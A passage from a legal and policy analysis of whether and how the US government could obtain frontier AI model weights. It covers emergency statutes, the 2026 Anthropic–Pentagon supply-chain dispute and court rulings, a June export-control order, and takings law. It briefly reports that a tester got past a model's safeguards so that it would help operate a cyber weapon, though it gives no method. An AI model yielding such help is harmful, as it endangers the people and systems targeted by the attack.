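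In a war, the wire power would give the government a better argument, since customers reach a model through cables. The Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment incidental to transmission, which covers the cables and switches at a data centre but arguably not the machines that compute the answers. Even on the government's reading, the president could authorise only "use or control" of a facility and its equipment, and the Act doesn't mention keeping a copy of what the facility stores. He could more easily cut a data centre off from its customers, which would deny them the model without giving it to the government.

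The memorandum also says that the radio power "has never been utilized". But the Code's notes list an order of 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, on the use and control of radio stations. Neither source gives an example of the power being used to take over a computer.

### Property with a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the emergency law presidents use most. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, place it at the centre of the modern American sanctions regime. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, IEEPA lets him block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest (U.S. Code, *International Emergency Economic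 Powers*).

A government lawyer might argue that a foreign investor has an interest in an American developer's weights. SoftBank, a Japanese company, has invested heavily in OpenAI, for instance. The phrases "any interest" and "direct and compel" are both broad, and the lawyer could read the second as allowing an order to transfer the weights to the Pentagon. The developer would answer that a foreign shareholder owns shares in the company and has no interest in its individual files, and that giving the Pentagon a copy does nothing about a foreign threat.

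The structure of the Act supports the developer's case. Congress put confiscation in a separate paragraph, which applies only while the country is fighting an armed conflict or after a foreign state or its nationals have attacked it. The president may then take the property of foreign people, organisations or countries that he determines planned, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. This could cover a copy of a hostile country's model held in the United States, but it doesn't cover an American developer's property. If the president could use an ordinary power to "compel" a transfer instead, the limits on confiscation would be rather pointless.

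The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read large powers into IEEPA's verbs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it held that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. Six justices agreed on that reading, but only three of them also relied on the major questions doctrine and said that it has no exception for emergency statutes. A developer could therefore cite that passage, but not as the Court's holding. The case concerned taxes and left the meaning of "direct and compel" largely open, but it suggests that a president would need clearer statutory language than that phrase to take domestic property under IEEPA.

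IEEPA is much better suited to keeping weights in the country than to seizing them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use it to stop a developer from moving money, equipment or weights abroad, and that nationalising the company without Congress would be much harder. An exemption for "informational materials" might protect some transfers, but it doesn't cover certain exports already subject to export controls. A blocking order could therefore keep a company from moving abroad, but it wouldn't give the government a copy of the company's model.

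### Condemnation and secrecy orders

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* explains that this power can reach movable property as well as land. But an official also needs authority from Congress to acquire the property. The general statute, the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by condemnation* (40 U.S.C. § 3113), covers real estate and requires a court proceeding. It lets officials who already have power to acquire land for public uses condemn it when they consider this necessary or advantageous.

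Such an official could in principle condemn a data centre's land and building, but this would not transfer ownership of the developer's weights, just as condemning an office block would not give the government its tenants' patents. The developer or cloud provider would also learn of the case and might have time to move the weights. Federal law allows the government to take title more quickly, but the U.S. Code's *Irrevocable commitment of Federal Government to pay ultimate award when fixed* requires the head of the agency to believe that the final award will probably fall within any price limit set by Congress.

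Invention secrecy orders have limited relevance here. The patent office can show a patent application to defence agencies if publishing it might harm national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* limits each order to a year but allows renewals, and longer periods during wars and declared emergencies. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for damage caused by the secrecy or for the government's use of the invention.

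A patent application describes how an invention works and doesn't need to include a trained model's weights. A developer can avoid a patent secrecy order by keeping its methods as trade secrets and not filing an application. If it does file, an agency may learn something about how the developer builds its models, but the order only restricts what the applicant may publish and gives the agency no right to enter a server room or demand a file.

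### How the statutes compare

| Statute | Could it yield a copy? | Could it yield control? | Use since the Korean War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18, Military Selective Service Act | Possibly, if weights count as "articles or materials" | Possibly, through possession of a facility after a refusal | The president delegated the power to place orders in 1991; the Code's notes mention no seizure |
| Title 10, § 4882 | Possibly, in war or when war is imminent | Possibly, if a data centre counts as a plant | The Code's notes mention none |
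| Section 706, Communications Act | Not by its terms | Doubtful, with a better case in war | No takeover known |
| IEEPA | Only from foreign participants in hostilities or attacks | It can freeze transfers, but probably not put an American developer's model in government hands | Yes, constantly, for sanctions |
| Condemnation under 40 U.S.C. § 3113 | No | Of land and buildings, but not of the model | Yes, for public works |
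| Invention secrecy | No | No | Yes, for patent applications |

The Code's notes list no uses of section 18 or § 4882, but they don't record every use of a statute, so this is weak evidence that nobody has used them. These are the only statutes in the table that combine an order for goods with a power to take over an American company's premises, so a developer should worry about them more than about IEEPA, even though presidents use IEEPA far more often.

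### What Congress could add

Congress could remove most of the doubt with a short statute that defines model weights as property the president may requisition, requires the developer or cloud provider to deliver the keys along with the file, and sets a method for calculating compensation. The government would no longer need to argue that a file is an article or that a data centre is a factory. The statute would also provide the clear authorisation that the three justices demanded in the tariff case. The Constitution would still require payment, and a developer could still raise other constitutional objections.

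The Second War Powers Act of 1942 is a precedent for a broader power over premises and their contents. It allowed officials to condemn real property together with "any personal property located thereon or used therewith" when they considered it necessary for war purposes, and to take possession as soon as they had filed the case. That power has lapsed, but similar wording today would cover a data centre's servers as well as the building. Congress would still need to mention copies if it wanted the government to keep the weights after returning the machines.

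Congress also has wide discretion over who holds such a power. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of the Federal Power of Eminent Domain to Nonfederal Entities* (2008) notes that Congress can give eminent domain even to private corporations. Congress could therefore let a defence contractor acquire and run a seized model, so the government would not have to run it.

Congress could also use its legislative power to protect developers. It could bar agencies from obtaining weights under section 18, § 4882 or the DPA without a judge's approval, or require officials to delete every copy when an emergency ends. It could also limit a takeover to running the model on the developer's own servers, with a record of everyone who reads the weights file. Such a law would restrain officials only if someone could discover a breach, but they could no longer argue that an old statute about factories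 already gave them permission.

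## What has the US government demanded so far, and what has it been given?

The US government has not publicly demanded the weights of any frontier model. In 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of Claude, and when the company refused, the Pentagon shut it out of defence work. In a separate dispute in June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users for 18 days. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to put models on classified government systems. If a developer can no longer reach a copy held there, the government is closer to holding the weights than any of its threats has brought it.

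### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin set out this mostly undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order calls the Pentagon the Department of War, the name the administration now prefers.

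Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. For a long time this caused no dispute. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

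In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

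Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei did not, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and keep it away from the department's partners, or might instead use the DPA to make the company provide its services without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, having already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

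The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that depended on it six months to stop. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told every military contractor to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The administration did not carry out its threat to use the DPA.

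Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", which meant use of the models, not a copy of the weights. The demand is slightly odd, because Claude was already running on Pentagon systems and Anthropic could not switch it off there. Officials could have broken the usage policy without asking, except where the model itself refused. They may have wanted legal cover, since a breach of contract could have ended up in court. They also needed Anthropic for new versions, because the company cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. To improve it, Anthropic has to train and supply a replacement.

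### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company received formal notice a day later. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives executive agencies in general a similar power. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

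The reasons for the designations came from a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he called the company hostile. On 4 March, after the designations were signed, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

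Anthropic responded to his technical claim with evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after supplying it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The government offered no rebuttal and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. By August, the government no longer disputed Anthropic's claim that it had no kill switch.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the president's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March while the case went on. The other challenge went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According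 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held, among other things, that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. In her reading, this covers covert acts and hacks, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term and offering to leave if the customer won't accept it.

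The Pentagon had also skipped steps. The statute requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth said none were reasonably available but gave no sign of having considered any. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

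Lin went further and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on what officials had written at the time. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before the dispute became public. Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

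Anthropic lost on one point that matters for a dispute over weights. It had argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the president authority to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin found that the company had made this argument only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. But telling agencies what to buy is very different from ordering a company to surrender property, so this finding would do little to help a president defend a seizure.

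The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The administration was divided about the company. A week after the ruling, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was standing by the ban despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

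### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one in case No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They relied on differences in wording between FASCSA and section 3252, and did not say that Lin had misread section 3252.

FASCSA refers to the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review explains that the majority read "manipulate" to require no bad intent, which made a supplier's reasons for changing a product's function irrelevant. On that reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks.

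The judges also accepted that the risk was real enough to justify the ban. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The opinion cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

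Lin's account of what seem to be the same events makes that evidence look rather weak. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model and not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court was deciding only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, not whether Claude was dangerous, and that it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim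 that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It held that the Pentagon could give Anthropic a hearing after the ban instead of before it. It also rejected the retaliation claim, because Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without punishment and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic's leaders published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

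The two courts therefore disagree about why the government acted, although they were interpreting different statutes. Lin's view fits the officials' words better, at least on the contractor boycott and the public denunciations. The majority's view explains why the dispute started. If Anthropic had accepted the clause in January, Hegseth probably would not have banned the company over Amodei's essays.

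Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and thought it should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

#### What the ruling means for a developer that hosts its own model

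FASCSA lets the government exclude a product but not take one. But the D.C. Circuit's reading could push developers towards giving up copies of their weights. The National Law Review points out that a company that sells software as an online service might count as a risk, because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay and so could "deny" the government access. A developer that serves its model only through an API can also cut off customers. Officials could tell it that the way to remove the risk is to install the weights on a government network.

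However, a developer that agreed could still be designated. Anthropic could not switch off the Claude models on Pentagon systems, but the Pentagon banned the company anyway because of how it had trained them. After that precedent, a government that wanted to be sure of a model's behaviour might ask to do the fine-tuning itself, which would require the weights.

### What has happened since

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners "into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* says Anthropic also argued that Hegseth bypassed the statute's rules on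 notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges overlooked plain evidence of retaliation. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. The full court had not announced a decision by then, and the parties had not announced a settlement.

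In California, Lin's order became a permanent injunction, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there. The government had appealed her earlier, temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In practice, the Pentagon needed only one valid designation. Contractors must still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, but they may not know how far the ban extends, such as whether it covers accounting software that includes Claude.

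Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation and noted reports that investors valued the company at more than $900 billion. Anthropic refused, lost its largest military customer and survived, which could give some encouragement to a developer threatened over its weights, though a smaller company might not survive.

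In November a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Copies of the models could still remain on the systems where they ran. Anthropic cannot inspect those systems, so it would need the Pentagon, its contractors or the cloud providers to prove that they had erased every copy. Any surviving copy would be an old version, but officials who loaded it again would be running it against Anthropic's wishes.

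### The June export-control order

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It relied on a different area of law from the Pentagon's designations, and probably on a power that can take effect within a few hours.

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau ordinarily controls a new item by publishing a rule and taking comments. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular item, effective at once and without consultation. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce did not publish the legal basis for its June order, but Rozenshtein thought it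 was most likely an "is informed" letter.

The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This is why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and its foreign users in America as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported the shutdown the next day.

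#### What was Anthropic exporting?

Rozenshtein called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and he considered three things the government might have been controlling. The weights are the best fit, because they are technology that someone could send abroad. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had briefly put weights on the control list, until Trump rescinded the rule. But customers who use a model through an API never receive its weights, so controlling the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers it would have needed to fix whatever was worrying the government.

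Commerce could instead have targeted dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and a model's answer could arguably qualify. That would justify blocking particular answers, but to justify a complete ban on foreign access, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them.

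It could also have claimed that using a model from abroad is itself an export. This is the weakest of the three theories. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to such use, which suggests that the power did not already clearly exist.

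#### Two accounts of the same flaw

The two sides agreed that somebody had found a way past Fable's safeguards but disagreed about almost everything else. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a user could get the model to help operate a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

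Anthropic described the flaw as narrow. It said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government's stated reason for the order was harder to accept because it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on competing models with comparable abilities, and because Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But nobody outside the dispute could test either account, because the technical evidence was not public.

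The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's report of a security flaw shows that a cloud provider deals with the government on its own behalf, and that what it tells officials can lead them to act against the developer whose models it hosts. Reporting a flaw is responsible, and it does not suggest that Amazon would hand over a customer's weights.

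The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress. Both sides had wanted the controls to end quickly, because Anthropic was losing the use of its best products and officials risked frightening investors and customers away from American AI companies.

A licence requirement lets the government forbid a transfer but not order one. The weights stayed on the same machines throughout the 18 days, and the government gained no new ability to run either model. Still, a government that can switch off a company's main product overnight could offer to lift the order in return for a copy of the weights. Nothing on the public record suggests that officials made such an offer in June.

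### What developers have given by agreement

The US government has obtained more from developers through contracts than through pressure. The arrangements differ in whether a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control and in who runs the computers that hold it.

| Arrangement | Does the government get the weights? | Who runs the machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | A copy ran there, beyond Anthropic's reach; whether officials could extract the file is not public | The Pentagon, its contractors or cloud providers |
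| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | A copy runs on a government supercomputer; the right to move it is not public | Apparently the laboratory |
| Pentagon agreements of 2026 with eight other companies | Not public | Not public |
| Mythos for federal agencies | Use confirmed, delivery of weights not | Not public |
| Testing before release | Testers need access, not usually a copy | Probably the developer in most cases |
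| Draft civilian procurement terms | A lasting right of use, not a copy | Whoever hosts the model |

#### Classified networks

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. Lin's order gives the fullest public description of how these deployments work. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it and decide whether to approve it, while Anthropic answers questions. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot interfere with the model.

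Under this arrangement the developer gives up practical control of a copy, but it keeps ownership, and the contract still limits what the customer may do. Neither the company nor the government has said publicly who runs the servers and holds the keys, so it is unclear whether anyone at the Pentagon could extract the weights. Claude Gov was delivered through partner platforms, so the people with the most access may well have worked for a cloud provider.

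OpenAI's installation on Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer is the clearest case of a model on the government's own hardware. Administrators of such a machine can usually access any file stored on it, unless the developer has encrypted the file in a way that keeps them out.

By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. The phrase "models and services" could describe anything from a file on a Pentagon server to a sealed service that a supplier operates. The agreements also make a seizure less likely in one respect, because with eight willing suppliers the Pentagon has less reason to fight a ninth for its weights, unless the ninth's model is far better than the rest.

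#### Access before and after release

The government kept using Anthropic's newest work while it fought the company in court. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, its new model of April 2026, and later gave government partners access. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it that month. She saw this as a sign that officials did not believe the company was a saboteur. The Pentagon's critics also see it as evidence that the country can keep access to a model even if the company that makes it refuses to change a contract.

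Testing before release is another form of access. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 that let it examine new models before and after launch. Testers can do most of this by sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can also host a version without the usual safeguards if they need one.

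#### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security. The framework under it was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

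They also could not check what a developer must hand over. The framework might give officials an account on the developer's servers, which would leave the weights there, or it might require a copy for testing on government machines, which would give the government a new frontier model before the public had heard of it. The developers that have the text presumably know which it is. There is no public evidence that the framework requires a copy, but nobody else can rule that out until the government publishes the text.

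#### A right of use that the developer cannot withdraw

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted terms that would require AI suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose. The terms would extend the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic to civilian contracts.

A licence to use a model does not oblige the developer to deliver the weights. A developer that hosts the model can still turn it off, and the government would have to sue for breach of contract. The licence would matter much more where a copy is already on a government network. If the government kept running that copy after the developer withdrew its consent, it would be seizing the weights, unless a licence had given permanent consent in advance. With such a licence, the developer's objection would have little legal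 force.

This would come close to a lawful seizure by contract, though a right to use a system might not let the government copy the weights to other machines or fine-tune them. A company can decline to sell to the government, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it may fear further consequences if it does, so its consent may not be entirely free.

### Soft nationalization

Some writers on AI policy expect the state to gain influence over frontier developers gradually, through contracts, licensing, export rules and threats, without buying or confiscating a company. They call this soft nationalization. The owners keep their shares and the staff keep their jobs, but officials gain more say in what the company builds and whom it serves.

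Much of what happened in 2026 fits the description. Conner sees a licensing system that nobody has legislated for. Rozenshtein argued that if Washington means to treat frontier models as national security assets that it can switch on and off, Congress must set proper standards and a defined process. Amodei had asked for something similar only days before the June order. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that independent assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Harris and Cho worry that such measures may discourage innovation and make contractors wary of American AI companies, although they note that public use of Claude surged after the dispute.

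The label fits less well in other ways. The government excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, which it would hardly have done if it were steadily taking control of the company. The Pentagon ended the year without the product it had called exquisite, Commerce switched off two models and then relented, and other agencies kept working with the company throughout. This looks more like several departments using whatever powers they had than a plan to control a developer. That is little comfort, because the same powers remain available to an administration that does have such a plan.

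As of late November 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of the US government seizing a frontier model's weights, and Anthropic did not allege one in either lawsuit. The six-month phase-out came closest, because the president threatened to prosecute Anthropic if it did not help, and the Pentagon kept using Claude after denouncing the company. But Anthropic had offered to keep serving the military during the switch to another supplier, so the Pentagon was not using the model over Anthropic's objection. The public record is fairly good evidence that no company has lost its weights in an open fight with the government. It is much weaker evidence against covert copying or an order that a company is barred from disclosing, because neither would normally become public.

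## Would the courts stop a seizure in time?

A developer that receives an open order for its weights, with a few days to comply, has a fair chance of getting a judge to block the order. Once the government has the weights, a court can do much less to help. In the leading precedent, a case about seized steel mills, the government lost, but it had already held the mills for nearly eight weeks.

### The steel seizure of 1952

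During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. President Truman thought a stoppage would endanger national defence, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, according to FindLaw's text of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

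A judge refused the steel companies a temporary restraining order on 9 April. Another judge granted a preliminary injunction on 30 April, but the appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 May and ruled on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. It held by six votes to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills.

Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim statutory authority. The Defense Production Act (DPA) then included a seizure procedure, but the government admitted that it had passed this over as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Black also rejected the argument that the president could take the mills as commander in chief, writing that taking private property to keep production going was a job for "the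 Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

The companies got their mills back after the ruling. If the government had seized model weights instead, it would have needed only a few hours of those 55 days to copy them, and the same ruling would have helped the owner far less.

### Seizing weights with and without a statute

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is greatest and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where events may matter more than legal theory. When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb".

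Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided ways to take industrial property and Truman had used none of them. One was section 18 of the draft law, which lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill a military order.

If a president ordered a developer to deliver its weights, citing only his constitutional powers, the government would argue that Congress has never legislated on seizing weights, so the order falls in the twilight zone. The developer would answer that section 18 is still in force, that the president ignored its conditions, and that Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse. The developer has the better argument and would probably win.

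The government might still have one legal argument. Justice Harold Burton, who voted against Truman, wrote that the Court was not deciding what a president could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack. A president might say that a hostile state was about to attack with a comparable model and that the military needed this one for defense.

*Youngstown* best protects a developer when the president acts without citing a statute. Government lawyers know why Truman lost, so they would almost certainly cite one. The dispute would then be about wording, such as whether "allocate" in the DPA can mean "hand over". If a court accepted the government's reading, the order would have what Jackson called "the strongest of presumptions" in its favor.

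### Property, payment and the owner's remaining copy

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' applications and could disclose some of it to the public.

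The Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property. The right to exclude others is central to that property interest, so an owner loses it when others are allowed to use the secret. The Court called it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data, because the data's economic value lay in the company's exclusive access. A developer could use the same reasoning if the government argued that the developer still had its own copy of the weights. The developer would have to show that it had kept the weights secret, which is easy for a company that sells only API access and impossible for one that publishes its weights.

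*Monsanto* is less helpful to a developer that has already given the government a copy. The Court held that a company that submitted data after 1978 knew how the law allowed the agency to use them, so it had no takings claim when the agency did so. Monsanto had a good claim only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute explicitly promised to protect trade secrets. A contract clause that bars officials from copying the weights would therefore help with a takings claim as well as against a rated order.

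The Court extended full protection to movable goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal scheme to support prices required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) explains that the Court treated this as a categorical physical taking, so the growers didn't have to show severe economic harm. Legal Planet's *Breaking News* (2015) reports that only Justice Sonia Sotomayor rejected that view, though three other justices disagreed with the majority on another point.

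A copied file fits *Monsanto* better than *Horne*, because the developer still has its weights, whereas the growers in *Horne* lost their raisins. But *Horne* could matter if the government required developers to hand over a copy of their weights before selling a model. SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* records the holding that the government cannot make growers give up property without compensation as a condition of selling raisins across state lines. The government would cite *Monsanto* and compare frontier models to pesticides, which are dangerous enough to need a licence. The developer could reply that officials can test a model without keeping it.

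#### Why the clause seldom stops a taking

In *Monsanto*, the trial judge had barred the agency from using the data. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong, because the company could seek compensation under the Tucker Act, a law that lets people sue the federal government for money. The Court also read "public use" very broadly, requiring only that a taking have a "conceivable public character", even if the company's competitors benefit most. National defence plainly meets that test. If a statute authorises the seizure, the Takings Clause therefore mostly determines what the government must pay.

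It is different if no statute authorises the seizure. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the steel companies needed no injunction because they could recover full compensation later. The Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything when officials took their property unlawfully. Justice William O. Douglas added that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because only Congress can pay for one. A developer seeking an injunction should therefore argue first that the order is unauthorised. If it starts by claiming compensation, the judge may let the seizure go ahead and decide what the government owes later.

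According to Legal Planet, the growers in *Horne* did not have to pay their fine first and then sue for compensation. A developer facing penalties for refusing an order could likewise try to raise the taking as a defence, but that defence would be much weaker if the government had offered to pay.

#### What is lost secrecy worth?

Courts normally measure compensation by the property's market value at the time of the taking (*Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, 2015, citing *United States v. 50 Acres of Land*). The weights of closed frontier models have no public market, so a court would need another way to value them.

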